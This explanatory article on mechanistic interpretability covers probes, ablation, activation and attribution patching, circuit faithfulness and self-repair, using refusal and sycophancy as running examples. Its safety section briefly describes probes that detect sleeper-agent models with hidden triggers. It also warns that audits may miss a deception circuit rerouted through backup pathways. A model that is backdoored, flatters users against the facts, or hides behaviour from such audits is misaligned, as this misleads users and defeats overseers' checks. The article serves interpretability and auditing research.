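# Finding the parts of a language model that cause refusal, sycophancy and other behaviours

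## What it means for part of a model to cause a behaviour

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. They decline some requests, usually answer in the language of the question, recall facts, and sometimes agree with a user who is wrong. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network for the parts that produce such behaviours.

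The field's older tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the peak of this work to 2016–2019. Probing showed that networks contain many kinds of information, but not whether they use it. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they switch off or overwrite part of the network while it runs and see how the output changes. Much of the disagreement about which parts matter arises because the parts where a probe can detect a property are not always the parts where an intervention changes the output.

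### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models share one design, the transformer. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting state of the *residual stream* at that token's position. A stack of layers follows (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta whose parameters anyone can download), and each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the stream to a shared memory. If h stands for the stream as it enters a layer, the layer does two things in turn:

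h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Apart from some rescaling, the final state is therefore the starting vector plus everything the parts have added. This lets a researcher study one part separately by removing what it added and running the later layers on what remains.

The attention step consists of *attention heads*, which carry information between positions. At each position, a head scores the current and earlier positions for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. For example, a head at the last token of a question can bring in information from a name the user typed twenty words earlier.

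*Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) neurons* work on one position at a time. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream with a number, its activation a, and adds the vector a·w to the stream, where w is fixed after training. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1,000 heads and 459,000 neurons. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats both heads and neurons as units that add vectors to one shared space. A *component* is any part of a model that researchers can intervene on separately. A *circuit* is a set of components, with the connections between them, that researchers think explains a behaviour on a stated set of inputs.

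After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for meaning in *directions* instead. The stream's state h at one position is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction v is a fixed vector of length one in that space. The *coordinate* of h along v is the product v·h, which measures how far h extends in that direction. A common way to find a candidate direction for refusal is to average the state over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. *Steering* means adding or subtracting such a vector while the model runs. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts correspond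 to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

### Behaviours as numbers

To test whether a component affects a behaviour, researchers need a number that changes when the behaviour does. This is often a *logit difference*, the model's score for one possible next token minus its score for another.

Refusal means declining a request, and a common measure is the log-odds that the model's reply opens with a refusal. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) found mean log-odds of 4.9 on harmful prompts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, or a probability of about 99 per cent. Language choice means which language the model replies in, and can be measured as the score of a word minus the score of its translation. Factual recall means completing a statement such as "The capital of Australia is", with the correct word scored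 against a wrong one. Tool use means emitting a structured call to an outside program, such as a search engine, instead of ordinary text, and one measure is the probability of the token that opens the call.

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistake. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly when the user offers no opinion, so ignorance cannot explain the error. Free-text answers need a grader and a rule for what counts as sycophancy. The rule in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) allows "I understand why you might think that" if a correction follows, but usually counts "You are right" as sycophancy even when the model goes on to explain why the user is wrong.

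### A user who thinks the capital is Sydney

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Canberra". Another user asks the same question but adds, "I believe it is Sydney", and the model answers "Sydney". The logit of "Sydney" minus the logit of "Canberra" is negative in the first conversation and positive in the second, and that shift is the behaviour to explain.

Two heads are active at the last token before the answer. One, in an early layer, copies the user's opinion from the word "Sydney" into the residual stream. The other, several layers later, copies whichever answer the model has reached by then. A probe can detect "Sydney" in the output of either head, so this test doesn't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues found heads of both kinds in three open-weight models.

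The two heads differ in the conversation without an opinion, where the late head carries "Canberra" and the early head carries no answer. The late head is thus a *readout* of the choice between the two cities, which means that we can predict the behaviour by measuring the head, whether or not the head helps to produce it. A component is a *cause* of a behaviour if changing its output, then letting the rest of the computation run, changes the behaviour.

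By that definition, the late head is also a cause. Removing it weakens the model's support for "Sydney", and replacing its output with its output from the other conversation moves the answer towards "Canberra". But the late head would deliver any answer this way, including a correct answer to a chemistry question. It therefore helps explain why the model names a city, but not why the model prefers the user's city to the right one. The question of which part causes a behaviour is incomplete until someone specifies what the behaviour is being compared with.

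### Four claims about a signal

A researcher who reports finding "Sydney" inside the model might mean that the signal is present, that changing it changes the output, that the behaviour depends on it, or that the model uses it when nobody intervenes. Other fields make similar distinctions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and distinguishes four kinds of internal state: those that merely carry information, those whose information is useful for some goal, those that hold it in a usable format, and those that the system actually uses.

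The easiest claim to support is that a model's activations carry information about a behaviour. In the loosest sense of "represents" that Baker and colleagues describe, a person's heart rate represents their excitement because the two are correlated. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain that if the activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer could encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. A powerful enough probe can also compute the property itself from incidental features, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random labels.

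To test whether changing a signal changes the output, a researcher might add a "Sydney" vector to the residual stream in the conversation where the user gave no opinion. If the model now says "Sydney", the vector is enough to produce that answer under those conditions. A signal that a probe can detect may still fail this test. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), overwriting one attention output shifted an internal readout of language as expected but produced the predicted answer in only 1 of 80 pairs of prompts, compared with 29 when the whole residual stream was overwritten at the same layer. Even when the test succeeds, a strong intervention may affect the output through components that play little part in an ordinary conversation. Success therefore shows that the vector can control the answer, but not that the model normally produces the answer this way.

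Need calls for removal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) pairs the two tests in this way, adding directions to see whether they suffice for a behaviour and removing them to see whether the behaviour depends on them. If M is the measure of the behaviour, the *necessity* of a set of components is

1 − M(with the set removed) / M(with the model intact).

Removing the head that fetches the opinion should make the model answer "Canberra" again. But this test can overstate or understate a head's role. Removing the late head also stops the model from answering "Sydney", but it damages other answers too, so researchers have to check behaviours they did not mean to change. If a second head also fetches the opinion, removing either one alone has no visible effect, and a researcher who removes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

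Real models contain such substitutes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites earlier work on backup heads that take over when researchers disable the primary ones, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of six neurons that affect the use of "an" before a vowel, with most other neurons in the same layers switched off. The model's predictions diverged from normal by 4.56 on a standard scale without the six neurons and by 0.06 with all of them. One neuron alone reduced the divergence to 0.68, and a particular pair reduced it to 0.07, so the other four were nearly dispensable even though the group as a whole was necessary.

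The hardest claim to establish is that the model uses the signal in an ordinary run, where the change has to come from the conversation itself. A reasonable test is to take the run in which the user said "Sydney", set only that signal to its value in the matching run without the opinion, and measure how much of the shift disappears. A signal that strongly controls a behaviour when researchers change it can account for much less of that behaviour in this test. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu could steer sycophancy strongly along a single direction. But setting the coordinate along that direction to its value under an instruction not to be sycophantic removed only 30 per cent of the preference for sycophantic answers, while replacing the entire state at that layer removed 81 per cent.

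These claims cannot be ordered so that each one implies those before it. A model can use a component without needing it, because another component can take over if it is removed. A component can also affect behaviour even when probes find little in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in transformers that count objects in images, probes could read the count from certain last-layer tokens that no longer affected the answer. It also reports that overwriting middle-layer tokens changed the answer, although probes recovered little from those tokens.

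### Why the difference matters for safety

Monitoring has the weakest requirement, because a signal can help detect a behaviour without causing it. Barez and colleagues describe probes that flag "sleeper agents", models with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. The probes separate triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99 per cent, where guessing gives 50. A readout is enough for monitoring, provided that it tracks the right thing. The late head in the Sydney example would be a poor monitor for sycophancy, because it shows which city the model is about to name and would look the same if the model had got the fact wrong on its own.

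To repair a behaviour, engineers need to find its specific cause. Disabling the late head would weaken correct answers as well as sycophantic ones, whereas disabling the head that fetches the opinion would leave the route to "Canberra" in place. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn that edits may be unreliable if engineers mistake the path through which steering acts for the mechanism the model normally uses.

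The question is hardest to answer after training. Developers first train a *base model* to continue text, then train it further into an *instruction-tuned* model that acts as an assistant. Suppose that another round of training makes the model answer "Canberra" whatever the user believes. The early head may have stopped fetching the user's opinion, or it may still fetch the opinion while later layers no longer act on it. In the second case, an unusual prompt or some further training might bring the old behaviour back. Tests of the model's answers could give the same results in both cases. *Represented but misread* (2026) treats a model's judgement as two stages, encoding a text into an internal state and reading an answer from that state, and argues that post-training changes the reading. Barez and colleagues also warn that an audit may report that a circuit for deception is gone when a backup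 pathway has replaced it.

### Three views of where behaviour resides

One view is that a few parts cause a behaviour. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accounts almost fully for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B with about 200 neurons. Another view is that many components push the residual stream along a shared direction, and the position along that direction determines the behaviour, regardless of which components contributed to it. A third view is that many redundant parts cause the behaviour, and removing any one of them reveals little because the others can replace it.

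## Ablation and activation patching

Most of the evidence for and against these three views comes from two kinds of intervention. *Ablation* removes what a component adds to the residual stream, and *activation patching* replaces it with what the same component added in another run. In both cases, which parts appear to matter can depend on what the researcher substitutes for the component's output, which prompts they compare and how they measure the result.

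### The steps of an intervention

Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, but overwrite the output of one component with the saved value. Let the later layers compute as usual.
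4. Compare the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an ordinary run.
5. Repeat for the other components.

The network computes the same logits each time it runs on the same prompt, so any difference in step 4 comes from the overwritten activation. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component's output carries information about the landmark, and the answer depends on that information.

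The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so a component that only represents the language has the same output in both runs, and swapping it changes nothing. If the second prompt were the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching would find the parts that represent the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would find the parts that select which fact to recall.

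### Zero, mean and resample ablation

*Zero ablation* sets a component's output to zero. This assumes that zero means "no contribution", but training doesn't give it that meaning. A head might add nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may rely on that vector. Zeroing the head can then disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

*Mean ablation* replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts but keeps whatever they share, so the result depends on which prompts are chosen. The average may also be a vector that the component never produces.

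*Resample ablation* replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, called the donor prompt, so it is a form of activation patching. The replacement is a value the component really produces, but it carries content from the donor prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 donor prompts because the effect of ablation varied so much between them.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how the choice of ablation can determine which circuit counts as "true". Its example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its heads reads only the tokens' positions from the input, and these are the same whatever the text. The connection from the input to this head therefore looks irrelevant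 under resample ablation, which leaves the position information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and marked down three search algorithms for missing it. All three score perfectly against the resample circuit. Which circuit is right depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task, as it does under zero ablation.

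Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place these methods on a single scale. Let a be a neuron's activation on one prompt and a′ its activation on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. If m is the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a, an intervention can set the activation to

m − (λ/2)Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = 0 it has the same value on both prompts, and at λ = −1 it takes its value from the opposite prompt. Zero and mean ablation also correspond to some λ, but the researcher doesn't choose it and it varies from prompt to prompt. Two studies that ablate the same neuron may therefore remove different amounts of its signal.

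### Patching in both directions

Researchers call the run that gives the answer of interest the *clean* run and the altered version the *corrupted* run. In the Sydney example, the clean run could be the conversation where the user gives no opinion and the model answers "Canberra", and the corrupted run could be the one where the user suggests Sydney.

Patching from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the answer depends on a component's normal output. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether that output is enough to restore the answer. The two tests can find different components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head and one later neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron responds to the combination. Corrupting either one breaks the answer. Restoring only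 the head doesn't bring the answer back, but restoring only the neuron does, because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring a late component can therefore bring the answer back even if earlier components did most of the computation.

To compare effects across prompts, researchers rescale the logit difference:

(patched − target) / (plain − target)

Here "plain" is the logit difference in the run before any intervention, "target" is the logit difference in the run that supplies the new activation, and "patched" is the result. Suppose the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Sydney" is 4 without the opinion and −2 with it. Copying one head's output from the second conversation into the first lowers the difference to 2.5. The score is

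(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

A score of 1 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 0 means it moved the answer all the way to the target. This patch therefore left three-quarters of the preference for "Canberra" in place.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patch clean activations into the corrupted run and measure the effect as (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). On this scale 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration, so 0.75 would be a large effect. In a paper where 1 means no effect and 0 means the full effect, 0.75 would be a small one.

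### Why single interventions miss causes

Suppose two heads, A and B, both carry the information that a model needs to answer "Canberra". Either head might be enough, or later layers might need both. The table shows what happens in each case when a researcher intervenes on one head at a time.

| | Corrupt one head in the clean run | Restore one head in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | No change | The answer comes back |
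| Both heads are needed | The answer breaks | No change |

Removing heads one at a time misses heads that can substitute for each other, while restoring them one at a time misses heads that the model needs together. Patching in both directions finds both kinds in this small example, but real circuits mix the two arrangements, and several heads may back each other up.

Testing combinations could address this, but their number grows quickly. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many of these studies use, has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B has more than half a million pairs. Researchers often save time by estimating the effects of single components from gradients, but this does not by itself reveal the effects of combinations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a method that takes less computation than testing every combination. It removes a set of heads already known to matter,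 measures the effect of removing each remaining head, and subtracts the effect of removing that head from the intact model. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, and a backup head scores high.

### Testing a single connection

Ordinary patching changes the residual stream for every later component, while *path patching* changes only what one chosen component receives, and the others still receive the original values.

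Patching a single connection between components can distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot. Suppose head A affects the answer and head B, in a later layer, uses A's output. A may affect the answer only through B, or it may affect the answer directly while B strengthens or partly cancels A's signal. Patching A changes the answer in both cases, but patching only the direct connection from A to the model's output changes it only in the second. Researchers could also test entire routes from input to output, but Miller and colleagues note that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

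A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers test components or connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits made of specific connections in five models from Pythia, a family of small open models. One test of these circuits kept only the selected connections. The other, which they describe as more common, kept every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. This looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a high score on it may be weak evidence that the circuit has the right connections.

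### Choosing the prompts and the measure

Much of what researchers know about these choices comes from one task, indirect object identification. The model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. The circuit includes three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output.

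When Zhang and Nanda corrupted these prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, their patching experiments found at most one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of the method found all three. The name movers were the same in both experiments, but the new pair of prompts differed in the information that these heads carry.

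Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words instead of swapping the words. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, the middle MLP layers appeared two to five times as important for recalling facts with noise as with word swaps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that do not otherwise occur. The name movers gave the right name 58 per cent of their attention on ordinary prompts, but with noise they gave one name 26 per cent and the other 21 per cent. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible, though they do not conclude that the results from noise are false.

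Measuring the effect of a patch by the change in probability can also hide components. Two heads in the same circuit lower the score of the right name. The model gave this name an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03, and one of the two heads went undetected. Logit differences have no lower bound, and measuring them revealed both heads. Probabilities also exaggerate effects near a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

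Logit differences also have a weakness. A patch can damage the model so badly that it no longer favours either city in the Sydney example. In the corrupted run, this would raise the logit difference from −2 to 0. On Zhang and Nanda's scale, that counts as restoring a third of the preference for "Canberra", even though the patch has only broken the model. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the logit of each answer separately as well.

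### Faithfulness, necessity and completeness

After choosing components one at a time, researchers test the whole circuit C. Let m(clean) be the measure when every component behaves normally and m(base) the measure when the researcher has replaced them all. *Faithfulness* is the share of the behaviour that remains when only C keeps its normal activations:

F(C) = (m(only C normal) − m(base)) / (m(clean) − m(base))

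The earlier formula for *necessity* assumed that m(base) is zero. In general, necessity is the share that disappears when only C is replaced:

N(C) = (m(clean) − m(C replaced)) / (m(clean) − m(base))

Suppose the measure has a clean value of 4 and a base value of −2, a difference of 6. If it is 3.4 when everything except the circuit is replaced, that is 5.4 above the base value, so the circuit's faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 0.9. If replacing only the circuit lowers the measure from 4 to −1.4, the drop is also 5.4, so its necessity is 0.9 too.

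Arora and colleagues report *completeness* instead:

(m(C replaced) − m(base)) / (m(clean) − m(base))

Adding completeness to N(C) cancels m(C replaced) and leaves (m(clean) − m(base)) / (m(clean) − m(base)), which is 1. So completeness is 1 − N(C), and a good circuit has a completeness near 0, despite the name.

The two-head example shows why a circuit should be scored on both faithfulness and necessity. If either head alone is enough to produce the behaviour, a circuit containing only head A has a faithfulness of 1 and a necessity of 0. If the model needs both heads, the same circuit has a faithfulness of 0 and a necessity of 1.

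Researchers have not agreed on what score makes a circuit good enough. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful at 85 per cent. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest set of heads that keeps 90 per cent of the preference for the right answer. They try both zero and mean ablation and report whichever gives the smaller circuit. Circuit sizes from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Scores can also exceed 100 per cent, because a circuit that leaves out heads that oppose the right answer may produce that answer more strongly than the full model does.

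### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues use the term *Hydra effect* for what happens when researchers remove one component of a model and others compensate for the loss. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts and measured the direct and total effects of each attention layer. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when the researcher replaces the layer's output and later layers respond.

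In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers. After a removal, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn such backups from dropout, a training method that randomly switches parts off, but this model was trained without it.

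Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

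Possibly 30 per cent of this repair came from the final normalisation step rather than from heads or neurons. In this step, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up what remains. Zero ablation can change the scale so much that removing a helpful head raises the logit of the correct token.

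Researchers still disagree about the rest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* attributes it to dormant backup heads. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small changed the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the heads' separate effects. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the first removal identified the backups with a score of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best ranking based on the intact model and 0.5 for guessing.

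Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the compensating parts were active all along. They tested four instruction-tuned models on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues weakened these neurons in steps, using the λ scale, and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and similar units. A dormant backup should contribute the same amount until the loss passes some threshold and then contribute more. For 68 of the 81, the contribution instead followed a straight line:

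contribution = constant + γλ

For 52 of them γ was negative, meaning that they opposed the core neurons in ordinary runs and did so less when the core was weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the team could test in the name task followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The team had selected the 81 units for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

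*Conditional Co-Ablation* compares each head in only two states, with the main heads present or removed. A counterweight whose helpfulness increases linearly would pass this test as easily as a dormant backup, so the high ranking score does not distinguish between the two accounts. The steps along Ahmad and colleagues' scale are better evidence, and they support the counterweight account on the tasks tested.

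Self-repair can also follow interventions less extreme than removing heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL and found that the network recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from increased support by other heads and MLP layers. A smaller model also compensated when the heads kept running with their weights rounded to 4 bits.

### How far results depend on the method

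The circuit for the name task originally had a faithfulness of 87 per cent. Miller and colleagues scored it again with other reasonable methods, varying whether they replaced components or connections, which kind of ablation they used and whether they treated token positions separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. Averaging the percentages for each prompt also gave much higher scores than calculating one percentage from the averages.

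Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two competent analysts would describe the same model in the same way, as the European Union's AI Act might require. Mahale searched for circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings. Slightly fewer than half produced an acceptable circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to summarise each circuit's size and whether early, middle or late layers dominated. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different summaries 73 per cent of the time. Early layers dominated in about 48 per cent of the circuits and late layers in 44 per cent. Using the same measure throughout reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but 59 per cent of pairs still disagreed.

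Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the dominant layers differed in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The searches therefore found some real structure, but not reliably enough for an audit. The study tested only one small model on one task.

Circuits that look different can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, changing only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits differed but worked on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of them shared recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable in this way. A likely reason is that Mahale varied both the ablation and the measure, while Bayat Makou and colleagues kept both fixed. Changing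 the ablation can change what a circuit has to do.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes instability due to sampling a limited set of prompts from instability due to the corruption and other settings. In Mahale's experiment, holding the sample of prompts constant reduced disagreement between analysts by only a tenth of a percentage point, so using more prompts would not have made them agree.

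### Controls for a causal claim

Removing almost any large enough part of a network changes its output. To check that an effect is specific to the chosen components, researchers repeat the test on random components from the same layers with outputs of about the same size. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu replaced 3,000 connections selected for refusal, the mean log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt fell from 4.9 to −9.7. Replacing matched random sets left the mean between 4.5 and 4.7. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used a stricter control. From 5,000 random groups of three heads, it kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the answer and how far they shifted the model's output. Removing these groups instead of the name movers lowered the ranking score from 0.94 to 0.40 and did not expose the backup heads.

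Testing a circuit on new prompts also reveals whether it fits accidents of the examples used to choose it. Arora and colleagues selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. The spread across prompts matters as well as the average. Miller and colleagues found that the name circuit reproduced the model's behaviour well on average, but much too strongly on some prompts and much too weakly on others.

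Tests of unrelated abilities can reveal parts that contribute to every answer, like the late head in the Sydney example. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task. A researcher who studied only one behaviour could therefore mistake this layer for a cause specific to that behaviour.

A circuit can reproduce the first token of a reply without reproducing the rest. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared two refusal circuits of 10,699 connections each, found by different search methods. The circuits' faithfulness was 86 and 71 per cent when measured at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its first token. The researchers then let the model write full replies to harmful requests with only one circuit working normally. It refused 91 per cent of the requests with one circuit and 52 per cent with the other, compared with 98 per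 cent for the intact model.

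## Attribution: estimating many effects at once

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component or connection it tests, which is impractical in large models. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP layers (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu had 260,956 candidate connections to consider in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Patching each of the 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on 300 prompts would take about 138 million runs. Attribution methods estimate the effects of all the components or connections at once, from a few runs per prompt.

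### Change times gradient

Suppose a neuron's activation is a on one prompt and a′ on a matched prompt. Let m(a) be the logit difference as a function of that activation, with the rest of the first prompt's run unchanged. Activation patching measures m(a′) − m(a) directly. The *gradient* dm/da is the rate at which the logit difference changes when the activation moves slightly away from a. If that rate stayed the same all the way to a′, the effect would be

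m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × dm/da

This estimate is *attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023. It saves time because backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes the gradient for every activation in a single backward pass. Two ordinary forward passes give a and a′ for every component, so three passes in total are enough to score them all. For a head, whose output is a vector, the estimate multiplies the change in each coordinate by that coordinate's gradient and adds up the results.

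In the Sydney example, suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0.5 to 2.5 when the user mentions Sydney, and the gradient of the preference for "Canberra" is −0.3. The estimated effect is 2 × −0.3, so patching this neuron should lower that preference by about 0.6.

### When the gradient gives the wrong answer

The estimate fails when the gradient changes between a and a′. For example, m(a) = min(a, 1) rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. Changing a from 0 to 2 raises m from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1. Using the gradient at a = 0 gives an estimate of 2, while using the gradient at a = 2 gives an estimate of 0.

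| Gradient taken | Gradient | Estimate (gradient × 2) |
|---|---|---|
| At the top end, a = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| At the bottom end, a = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Averaged from 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first estimate misses the component's effect, and the second is twice the true size. *Integrated gradients*, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the average rate of change along the path. With a single variable, the exact average always gives the true effect, because adding up the rate of change along a path gives the total change. In practice, researchers average over a few points. Using a = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 gives an estimate of 0.8.

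Attention heads can saturate in a similar way. Once a head gives nearly all its attention weight to one position, raising that position's relevance score further hardly changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. *AtP* (2024) shows that attribution patching can therefore miss the signals that determine where a head attends. It corrects this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

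### How large the errors are

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice the measured effects.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured attribution's error on the five components with the largest true effects in each of several models and tasks. The average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 20 per cent on the name task and 53 per cent on factual recall. Attribution underestimated the effect of one head in GPT-2 small by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th by patching but 27th by attribution, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by attribution would have missed it.

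Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change. They correct for it by adding a term for how fast the gradient itself changes. For a single activation, this term is

½ (a′ − a)² × d²m/da²

If the term is large compared with the original estimate, the estimate is suspect. On GPT-2's name task, correcting only the suspect components achieved 97 per cent of the improvement from correcting them all, with 28 per cent of the computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error from 20 to 4 per cent on the name task, but only from 53 to 49 per cent on factual recall. A single correction would also do nothing for min(a, 1), because the curve is straight at both ends, which makes the extra term zero there.

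Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. On a single prompt, the estimates for many components have errors of the same sign. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) therefore patched a sample of neurons, took the median error and shifted the estimates for the unmeasured neurons by that amount. With 256 exact measurements per layer in Google's Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26 per cent less error than using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

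How well attribution works in one model is weak evidence of how well it will work in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the results of attribution and activation patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions.

### Scoring connections with EAP-IG

Attribution can also score the connection from one component, u, to a later one, v. The score is the change in u's output multiplied by the gradient at v's input. Because that input is the sum of what all the earlier components added to the residual stream, the same gradient works for every connection into v.

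Hanna and colleagues introduced *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts (they used five). The method blends the vectors representing the tokens, so an intermediate input might be partway between "Colosseum" and "Louvre", although no text corresponds to it.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with the single-gradient version on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Both mostly picked the components that earlier researchers had found by patching, but the EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful on every task and more faithful on several. Overlap with a known circuit is a poor test of a new one because a circuit can contain most of the right components and still fail to reproduce the behaviour.

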